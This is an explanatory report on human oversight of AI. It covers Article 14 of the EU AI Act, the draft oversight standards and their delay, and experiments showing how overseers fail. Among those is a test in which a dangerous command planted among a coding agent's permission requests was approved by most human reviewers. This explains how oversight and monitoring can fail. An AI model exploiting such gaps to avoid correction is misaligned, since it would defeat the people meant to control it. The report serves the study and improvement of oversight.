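The European Union has turned human oversight from an ethical recommendation into a legal duty. An expert group listed it first among its requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019, and Article 14 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes it compulsory for high-risk AI systems. The law is more precise than the guidelines but covers less, since it leaves most of the group's well-being concerns to voluntary codes. As of December 2026, the duty does not yet apply, and the European standard that is meant to explain how to fulfil it is still a draft.

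### The expert group's seven requirements

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to its High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* came out in April 2019 and were voluntary. They set out seven requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight
2. Technical robustness and safety
3. Privacy and data governance
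4. Transparency
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. Societal and environmental well-being
7. Accountability

Under the first requirement, the group wanted people to know enough about AI systems to make informed decisions about them and, where possible, to be able to challenge them. It also described three arrangements for oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. With a human on the loop, people can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its economic and social effects, and decides whether and when to use it.

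A bank that uses AI for lending could have all three. A loan officer would approve each decision, a monitoring team would watch for a sudden rise in refusals, and the board would decide whether to use the system for mortgages.

The group thought that keeping a human in the loop was often neither possible nor desirable. For example, nobody could approve each decision of a fraud filter that checks thousands of card payments a second. The group advised that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

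Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that only four of the 52 members were ethicists and that industry had too much influence. He had helped to draft a list of AI uses that the EU should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. The final text described these only as "critical concerns". The AI Act later banned social scoring but doesn't cover military systems.

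### A self-assessment list with a stop button

The guidelines included a trial list of questions for developers. More than 350 organisations and individuals took part in the trial, and the group published a final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, in July 2020.

The list includes questions about which of the three oversight arrangements a system has, whether the overseers have had specific training, and whether there is a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely. It also covers whether users might rely on the system too much, become attached to it or develop addictive behaviour. For the video service in the first section, the accurate answer on addictive behaviour would have been yes.

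That answer would have had no consequences, because the list has no pass mark and the developer fills it in alone. Article 14 has close counterparts to the list's questions about training, over-reliance and the stop button, but not to those about attachment and addiction.

### The OECD and UNESCO texts

Meanwhile, governments were agreeing on broader principles. The OECD's 2019 text recommended safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination". The 2024 revision refers to human agency and oversight instead, and adds that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

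UNESCO's 193 member states adopted their recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. It extends oversight beyond the individual operator to "inclusive public oversight", and states that people should generally not cede life and death decisions to AI systems. Under the recommendation, people may choose to rely on a system because it works well, but a person or an organisation remains responsible.

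Neither text is legally binding, so courts can't enforce the OECD principles against a company. But the OECD's revised wording is close to that of the AI Act, which makes it easier for a government outside the EU to ask for similar things.

### Why oversight went into the law

In a white paper of February 2020, the Commission proposed making human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI. It explained that feedback on the guidelines had shown that existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements, but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. The white paper did not propose a requirement for societal and environmental well-being.

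The white paper also gave four examples of oversight that are clearer than the expert group's three labels. A person might have to approve a decision before it takes effect, such as a refusal of social security benefits. A person might review a decision afterwards, such as a rejected credit card application. A person might monitor a running system and be able to stop it, like the driver of an automated car. Designers might also set limits in advance, so that the car stops driving itself when its sensors become unreliable.

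The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### What Article 14 demands

Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that score people's creditworthiness, sort job applications or serve as safety components in the water supply. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

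1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

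The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation using it) to carry out, or do both. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Either can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

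The second ability, awareness of automation bias, is the weakest of the five because an overseer can be fully aware of the bias and still accept a wrong answer. The experiments in the next section show how often people do.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, the deployer also may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities. Such a waiver removes protection from some of the people a false match can harm most.

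Article 14 gives these powers to the overseer, not the loan applicant. The Act does give her a right to an explanation of the system's role in the bank's decision, and data protection law may entitle her to a human review.

### What became binding, and what happened to well-being

The Act turns most of the seven requirements into duties for high-risk systems, at least in part:

| Requirement of 2019 | Main duties for high-risk systems |
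|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Oversight under Articles 14 and 26 |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity under Article 15 |
| Privacy and data governance | Data quality under Article 10; privacy remains a matter for data protection law |
| Transparency | Instructions and information for deployers under Article 13 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for biased data under Article 10, and accessibility under Article 16 |
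| Societal and environmental well-being | No general duty; voluntary codes of conduct under Article 95 |
| Accountability | Documentation, logs and quality management under Articles 11, 12 and 17 |

The Act's preamble lists all seven as non-binding principles and suggests them as a basis for codes of conduct. The Act addresses human agency, as distinct from oversight, mainly outside its high-risk requirements, for example in its ban on manipulative AI.

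Only small parts of the sixth requirement became law. Developers of general-purpose models have to document energy use, and public bodies and some companies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. Otherwise, the high-risk rules protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which is a narrower aim than making people's lives go well. For example, the companion robots in the care home example might lead residents to see less of their families. Even if the Act classed the robots as high-risk, which it might not, the overseer would have no clear duty to step in until the isolation damaged somebody's health.

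One likely reason is that inspectors can test whether a stop button works, but they have no agreed threshold for loneliness. Legislators would have struggled to attach a fine to a well-being requirement when even IEEE 7010 sets no passing score.

### The draft European standard

JTC 21, the European standards committee for AI, is writing a standard to support Article 14. The draft is prEN 18229-3:2026. Its contents list, which DIN has published, shows the structure and subjects but not the requirements.

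The provider apparently starts from what could go wrong. The first subclauses cover risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe", the choice of oversight measures, cases in which people cannot technically intervene in real time, and "overload and conflict". The measures come in three categories:

- Retrospective review, in which people check outputs afterwards. This could suit a bank that can correct a wrongful refusal the next morning.
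- Alert-triggered intervention, in which a person acts when an alarm goes off.
- Continuous monitoring, in which somebody watches the system as it runs.

These categories correspond to the white paper's second and third examples. Its first example, approval before a decision takes effect, has no category of its own. The closest heading, on biometric identification, refers to "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". A bank could still require approval of every loan, but the headings suggest that the drafters expect most overseers to catch errors after the system has acted.

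Another group of subclauses covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, including "limitations on residual risk". Strict limits would prevent a provider from selling a dangerous system and relying on the customer's staff to make it safe, but the contents list gives no figures for them.

The draft goes further than Article 14 on automation bias, because it has a subclause on testing for the bias as well as one on awareness of it. A provider could test for it by inserting known errors into the output and counting how many the overseers accept. The two subclauses together fill less than a page, so they probably leave much of the method to the provider.

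The draft also sets requirements for four functions: disregard, override, reverse and "safe state transition". The Act uses these terms without defining them, but the bank's loan system shows how they might differ. A loan officer disregards a credit score if she makes up her own mind without it. She overrides a refusal by changing it to an approval. She reverses a decision that has already taken effect, for instance by reopening a credit line that the system closed yesterday. She can do this only if the bank kept a record of the old terms. To put the system in a safe state, she might stop it so that new applications go to staff instead of being refused automatically.

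The rules for biometric identification fill five subclauses, including one on reviewers' independence. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. Two reviewers who err independently would both confirm only one in a hundred. But if the second sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the rate stays at one in ten. The interface therefore has to hide the first answer until the second reviewer has decided.

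### Ninety seconds at the waterworks

A reaction timeframe is the time people have between an error and the harm it causes. Take an invented AI system that controls the pressure in a city's water mains. If it makes a certain error, a pipe bursts 90 seconds later. The alert takes 20 seconds to appear, the operator needs 45 seconds to understand it, and the correction takes another 15:

20 + 45 + 15 = 80 seconds

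She has 10 seconds to spare. But suppose a second alert appears at the same moment and she deals with that one first. It also takes 45 seconds to understand and 15 to act on, which adds 60 seconds:

| Seconds after the error | One alert | Two alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Alert appears | Both alerts appear, and she starts with the other one |
| 65 | She understands the problem | She understands the other problem |
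| 80 | She corrects the error | She finishes with the other problem |
| 90 | No harm | The pipe bursts |
| 140 | | She corrects the error, 50 seconds late |

This arrangement would have passed a test with a single alert. But the operator can be competent, attentive and free of automation bias and still fail, because she has more work than she can do in the time available.

Suppose each alert takes 60 seconds to handle. She can start at most 10 seconds late, so she will also miss the limit if the second alert comes less than 50 seconds after the first. If alerts arrive independently and at random, and she takes them in order, a standard result in queueing theory shows that she would miss the limit on about 17% of alerts at 12 an hour, when she is busy only a fifth of the time. At 30 an hour, she would be busy half the time and miss the limit on 46%. A manager who looked only at how busy she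 was might wrongly conclude that she could watch more pumping stations.

A clearer display would help if it cut the time she needs to understand an alert. To handle both alerts within 90 seconds, she would have to understand each in 20 seconds:

20 + 2 × (20 + 15) = 90 seconds

That leaves no margin. The waterworks could instead sort alerts by urgency, if the system can determine it, or employ a second operator. It could also have ordinary software lower the pressure after 75 seconds if nobody has responded. This last option is the most reliable, but people would then make the decision in advance, as with emergency braking.

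### The international documents

ISO and IEC have worked on the same subject independently of the European law. In 2024 they published ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers whether people can observe a system's state, how control passes from machine to person, what time and resources the handover takes, and how to verify that it works. Someone applying it to the waterworks would examine the 80 seconds themselves. ISO and IEC use technical specifications when a subject is not yet ready for a full international standard.

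*Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 42105, extends TS 8200 to human control and monitoring throughout a system's life cycle, in any type of organisation. National bodies began a 12-week ballot on the draft in November 2025, and the German comment period ran until 16 February 2026.

ISO/IEC 42105 isn't tied to one law, so a company outside the EU might find it more useful than the European draft. However, it only offers guidance, so a supplier's claim to follow it guarantees little to a customer. The European draft is also meant to provide a presumption of conformity with Article 14, but ISO/IEC 42105 does not provide one.

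### A duty postponed to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The legislators blamed late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

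The delay will last longer for some systems. If a company sells the first unit of a model before the deadline, it can go on selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment system that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without the oversight functions of Article 14. (The 2024 Act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.)

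The amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) skip from Article 11 to Article 17, so the wording of Article 14 has not changed. They also do not change the deployer's duty to appoint competent overseers, but they weaken the general duty on staff training in Article 4. Companies now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, without having to guarantee any particular level of it.

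The Commission can also limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15, including human oversight, for AI in products where product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties and products this affects. The Act's main requirements no longer apply to machinery, and the European Parliament and Council told the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. An engineer who designs the stop function of an AI-controlled press will therefore have to consult machinery law.

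### One finished standard, and one that is not

Smith explains that the committee designed EN 18286, the quality management standard that the Commission cited in October, to cover Article 17, not the article on human oversight. A provider that follows the standard can expect a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The consumer body ANEC, quoted by CEN-CENELEC, says the standard also addresses human oversight, but the provider still has to show by other means that people can oversee its product.

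The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 partly because the international standard understands "risk" differently from the Act.

The enquiry on prEN 18229-3 closed in Germany on 7 October, and the standards bodies had announced no outcome by early December. EN 18286 took almost nine months to go from the end of its enquiry to citation in the Official Journal. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the oversight standard in late June 2027, which would leave providers about five months to apply it before the first deadline. A second round of drafting could use up that time.

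The standards bodies had hoped to be faster. In its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN-CENELEC set a target of the last quarter of 2026 and asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. This may have saved time, but it also left more of the drafting to fewer people.

The European Commission's review could be difficult for a standard on oversight to pass. The Commission says its reviewers will use a checklist under which tests should be reproducible and requirements should concern the product rather than a company's competence or resources. These criteria work well for a stop button but less well for the waterworks, where safety depends on how many operators are on duty. The draft's subclause on the competency of biometric reviewers may also be hard to reconcile with the checklist,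 although Article 14 requires competent reviewers.

If the finished standard is inadequate, the Commission can reconsider writing its own "common specifications". It has also said it could issue guidance to fill gaps caused by the delay.

### Who sits on the committee?

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission supervises JTC 21. It argued that a few large companies dominate the committee's work. It wanted the public to know which organisations the experts work for and which clients the consultants represent, and it asked for the minutes and working documents to be published.

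The European Commission replied that more than half of the experts in a 2025 survey of JTC 21's working groups were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or universities. It also considered it reasonable for industry to play a central role, because the work requires technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the standards.

The survey does not settle the dispute. Its results are on a platform that outsiders can't read, and the Commission holds no official statistics. The "independent" experts may include consultants, and the complainant wants to know who their clients are. A count of experts is also weak evidence of who writes the text, since a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting, while a charity's expert may manage one a month.

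Outsiders cannot check the membership either. The platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and under the standards bodies' code of conduct, participants are not to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. The trade union confederation ETUC publishes its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) to open up the process, but the newsletter describes all ongoing projects as confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

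Some groups outside big industry have influential positions. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group that produced EN 18286. The trade unions and ANEC lead the task group on inclusiveness. The EU pays for much of this, with average annual grants of 1.37 million euros to ANEC and 366,000 euros to the trade union confederation, but that money has to cover standards on every subject. The environmental coalition ECOS follows the AI work without actively joining the technical discussions, so the environmental half of the expert group's sixth requirement has little support there.

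Corporate Europe Observatory suggested applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with their expertise. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest but a weak one to requiring disclosure, because experts can name their employers and still take part.

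The two sides also disagreed about access to documents. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by Public.Resource.Org, that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts this for standards it has cited in the Official Journal, which since October include EN 18286. But it argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The legal distinction is clear, but it gives people a right to read the standards only when it is too late to influence them.

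During the inquiry, Ombudswoman Anjinho asked whether the Commission has legal instruments to require more openness from the standards bodies. In her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of their work before approving it, and is trying to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

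The Commission won on the main charge, but the European Ombudsman announced the result two days later under a headline about the request for transparency, which could suggest that the complaint had succeeded. The Ombudsman's suggestions were not binding, and they came seven weeks after the German comment period on the human oversight draft had closed.

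## Do people placed in charge of an AI system actually control it?

People placed in charge of an AI system usually control it only in part. In controlled studies, they correct some of its errors, accept others, and occasionally replace a right answer with a wrong one. Oversight has worked best where people had information the system lacked, and worst where they had to approve a long series of routine requests, which is how many programmers have supervised AI agents.

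Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to override a high-risk system, but this ability is of little use to someone who can't tell when the system is wrong.

### Green's case against oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts on how officials should oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches.

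A restriction on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy, because having an official rubber-stamp the output may be enough. Even when people have discretion over the decision, they often use it badly. Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several US jurisdictions depart from algorithmic advice, but frequently to detain defendants whom the algorithm would have released. None of the seven documents precisely defines "meaningful" input. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists after training.

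Green sees an underlying mismatch. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, even though judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

Green also objects that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable and shift the blame to junior staff. For example, Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the system also blamed its users, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they hadn't chosen the system.

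In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular because the score is useful only if it can change a sentence, and in that case the court's worries about error and bias apply again.

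The point about blame is hard to answer. The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is less well supported, because many of the experiments behind such claims used people with no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they knew nothing about and had no stake in. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks from their own work. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in court, also cites research in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations.

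### How a reviewer can add errors

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong. Reviewers check every claim. They catch 40% of the errors, but also wrongly overturn 3% of the 950 correct decisions:

50 × 0.6 + 950 × 0.03 = 30 + 28.5 = 58.5

Review leaves about 58 errors, compared with 50 without review. Correct decisions are so much more common than errors that reviewers add more errors by wrongly reversing a small share of the correct decisions than they remove by catching a decent share of the errors.

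In general, let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch and *w* the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

With an error rate of 5%, *c* has to be more than 19 times *w*. The table compares some ways of getting there.

| Arrangement | Errors that remain | Errors that reviewers add | Total |
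|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Review as above | 30 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| Reviewers catch 60% of errors | 20 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
| Reviewers wrongly overturn only 1% | 30 | 9.5 | 39.5 |
| Reviewers check only 200 doubtful claims, which contain 40 of the errors | 34 | 4.8 | 38.8 |

Catching 50% more errors barely restores the benefit. Overturning fewer correct decisions helps much more. For example, the agency could require a second signature for every reversal. This would also block some justified corrections, but even if the catch rate fell to 30%, the total would be 35 + 9.5 = 44.5. The last arrangement works about as well without improving the reviewers' judgement, provided the system can identify which of its decisions are doubtful.

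These totals count every error equally. If wrongly refusing a benefit does far more harm than wrongly paying one, the agency might have staff review only the refusals and accept some extra mistaken payments.

### Doctors with right and wrong advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI assistant that cites medical sources, and could change their own. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Some of the gain may have come from thinking about each question twice.

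The physicians resisted wrong advice less well when it came with a convincing source. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. Physicians who thought a citation supported CORA's answer abandoned their own in 15 of 23 cases, while those who saw no supporting citation did so in 2 of 25. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so the questions may also have differed in difficulty.

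*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measures the effect of wrong advice but does not show whether the physicians would have done better without any.

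Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

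Results are much better when researchers test a working system instead of planting errors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. They corrected 477 that they had got wrong without the AI, while 32 became less accurate. This is compatible with the planted-error results because doctors often follow wrong advice when they receive it, but a good system rarely gives it, so they gain on average. If a hospital buys a system that is less accurate than the supplier promised, its doctors could do worse on average with the AI than without it.

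### Recruiters and lenders

In hiring, people can pass on an AI system's bias even when they start without one. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four candidates, two White and two non-White, had similar qualifications, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. For high-status jobs, the estimated chance that a participant favoured White candidates was 49% without AI advice. It rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only White candidates, and fell to 9% when the AI recommended only non-White ones. Some participants who called the recommendations poor still shifted towards them.

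Since the main candidates were about equally good, participants lost nothing by using the AI to break a tie. The experiment therefore doesn't show that they would have chosen a clearly worse candidate because the AI recommended it. But real shortlists contain many near ties, and an employer that breaks thousands of them in the same direction will shut out a whole group.

Professionals did little better in a larger experiment by the European Commission's research service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of job or loan applicants. The staff earned more if the applicant they chose performed well. Some decided alone, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI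 that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which factors their AI used.

Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because participants could still override it to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness. Even an attentive overseer may recognize that a recommendation is discriminatory and still believe that accepting it is part of the job.

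### A trial in which oversight worked

The best evidence for oversight comes from a US child protection agency, where teams of about five social workers decide which reported families to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in which teams could consult an algorithm for some families and not for others. The algorithm used past welfare records to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that a child would end up in foster care within two years. Teams did not have to consult it, and they made the final decision.

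Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated no more families overall. The teams investigated more of the children who were in fact at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health, but they did not investigate more high-scoring children, so they were not simply following the score. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they had less need to search through a family's history and could focus more on what had changed at home.

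Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate is less certain because legal and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the algorithm made the decisions. The tool's main developer also helps lead the research programme that the study belongs to. Still, hospital admissions are a much better outcome measure than agreement with a score, and the tool resembles one from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose documents Green criticised.

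The social workers had advantages over the résumé screeners. They knew the details of the latest call, which were not in the algorithm's data, and they discussed each case with colleagues.

### Better screens, training and lighter caseloads

Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, and a recent trial supports this. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make physicians question ChatGPT's advice when they should. The researchers gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases, three with deliberate errors in the advice. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

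With the traffic light, other models do part of the checking. This will help as long as they make different mistakes from ChatGPT, but if they all share an error, a green light could make a physician less careful.

Another common suggestion is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Green cites evidence that this can help. The physicians who used CORA did this, but still gave up their answer in about a third of the cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong. Designers should also make disagreement easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A form that requires a written reason for overriding the AI, but not for approving its answer, adds the same kind of effort.

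Training alone seems to be a weak safeguard. Physicians who took the 20-hour course in Pakistan were still susceptible to bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped. In the résumé experiment, participants who first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

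Giving each reviewer fewer cases might help, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes earlier research on time pressure and automation bias as inconclusive. More time may not help a reviewer who has no way to verify the output. Overload can still defeat the purpose of review. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, cites press reports that contractors grading conversations for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

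### Testing the overseers before relying on them

Green proposes making institutions prove that oversight works. Before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to publish a justification, including results from experiments in which people work with that algorithm. Developers could begin with cheap tests on laypeople and then test the officials who would use it. An elected body or the public would have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring overrides afterwards. Green models the proposal on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

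Green would reject some systems before anyone tested whether people could oversee them. Green wants governments to ban algorithms that violate basic rights, because accurate oversight would only make them look more respectable. In Green's view, people should decide alone if a decision depends heavily on individual circumstances and the algorithm is unreliable. If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, the algorithm can do most of the decision-making.

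*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's EU Policy Lab, recommends moving from oversight by individuals to a wider system of oversight. This system would set clear rules on when to override the AI and give decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

Institutional review has drawbacks. A council may lack the expertise to judge an experiment, and a supplier may update its system before the council has voted. A small agency also can't run a trial with thousands of families, but it can run a test with a few hundred old cases whose right answers it knows. The test should include plenty of correct outputs along with planted errors, so that the agency can measure both how many errors its reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly change.

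### Approving an agent's every move

An AI agent carries out a task through many small actions, such as running a command or changing a file, and may ask for permission before each. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, works this way by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

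Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness. A test with 1,053 paid professionals is more telling. The researchers replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

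An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught only six that it missed, so adding human approval to the check would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic ran the study before making the automated check the default for many customers, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a practice environment, where a deleted file would have done them no harm. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the test, and one can't judge a reviewer without that figure. Even so, a safeguard that fails six times in seven is weak, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

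Users pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some users may reject a plan because they want something different, but rejecting it for any reason requires reading it.

Singapore's 2026 guidance for AI agents takes a similar approach. According to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data in advance, and define "significant checkpoints" that require human approval. They should also test agents, and inform and train users. The framework treats automation bias as a reason to change how oversight works. Fintech News Singapore reports the regulator's concern that people over-trust systems that have been reliable before, and Mondaq, a legal publisher, lists regular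 audits and real-time monitoring among the remedies.

Suppose an agent handles a small company's invoices and takes 400 actions a day. The manager could let it read and draft freely, but require her approval for new suppliers and for payments above 1,000 euros. She can properly read three or four requests a day. The limit should also apply to the day's total, because otherwise she would never see an error repeated across forty invoices of 900 euros. The framework lets each organisation decide which checkpoints are significant, so a company in a hurry can choose very few.

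### When the system knows more than its overseer

An overseer who reads carefully must also be able to judge what she reads. The figures from Chanda and colleagues imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians judged each answer and were right in 82.6%, so they would have done better by accepting every answer. But they were also right in some cases where CORA was wrong. If they had switched to CORA's answer only when they were wrong and it was right, they would have reached 692 correct answers, or 94%.

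Other trials have found the same difficulty. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomised trial from the same year in which Everett and colleagues found that physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how hard it is to help human judges who know that a system is usually but not always right.

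More accurate systems make the reviewer's task harder. Suppose the benefits system improves until it gets only 10 claims in 1,000 wrong, while the reviewers stay the same. They catch 4 of the 10 errors but overturn about 30 of the 990 correct decisions, leaving about 36 errors instead of 10. They would reduce errors overall only if the share of errors they caught were more than 99 times the share of correct decisions they overturned.

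At that point, it makes little sense to have people repeat the system's work case by case. They can contribute more where they have information the system lacks, as a claims officer might after talking to the claimant. They can also check results against independent evidence and decide whether to keep using the system. In the child protection trial, researchers learned from hospital records that fewer children were getting hurt, and they could do this without predicting foster care better than the algorithm.

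## What does the guidance say about AI that persuades, flatters or befriends people?

Most of the guidance allows AI systems to persuade or befriend adults, provided they know what the system is doing and can refuse. The EU and China have gone further and banned some kinds of manipulation. Users' agency, which here means that their choices remain their own, is hard to protect because people often like the conversations that put it at risk.

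### Attachment, deception and nudging

*Ethically Aligned Design* has a chapter on affective computing, which covers systems that detect, simulate or influence emotions. In 2019 the IEEE Global Initiative noted that no robot could yet take a full part in an intimate relationship. It still advised makers of artificial carers and companions to design them to avoid isolating users from society, and not to market them as persons. It also advised makers to publish a notice that the product can cause attachment and interfere with relationships between human partners.

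The chapter allows designers to build an intimate system that psychologically manipulates its users if the users know about the manipulation and have opted in. Someone might reasonably agree to this in an app that helps them stop smoking.

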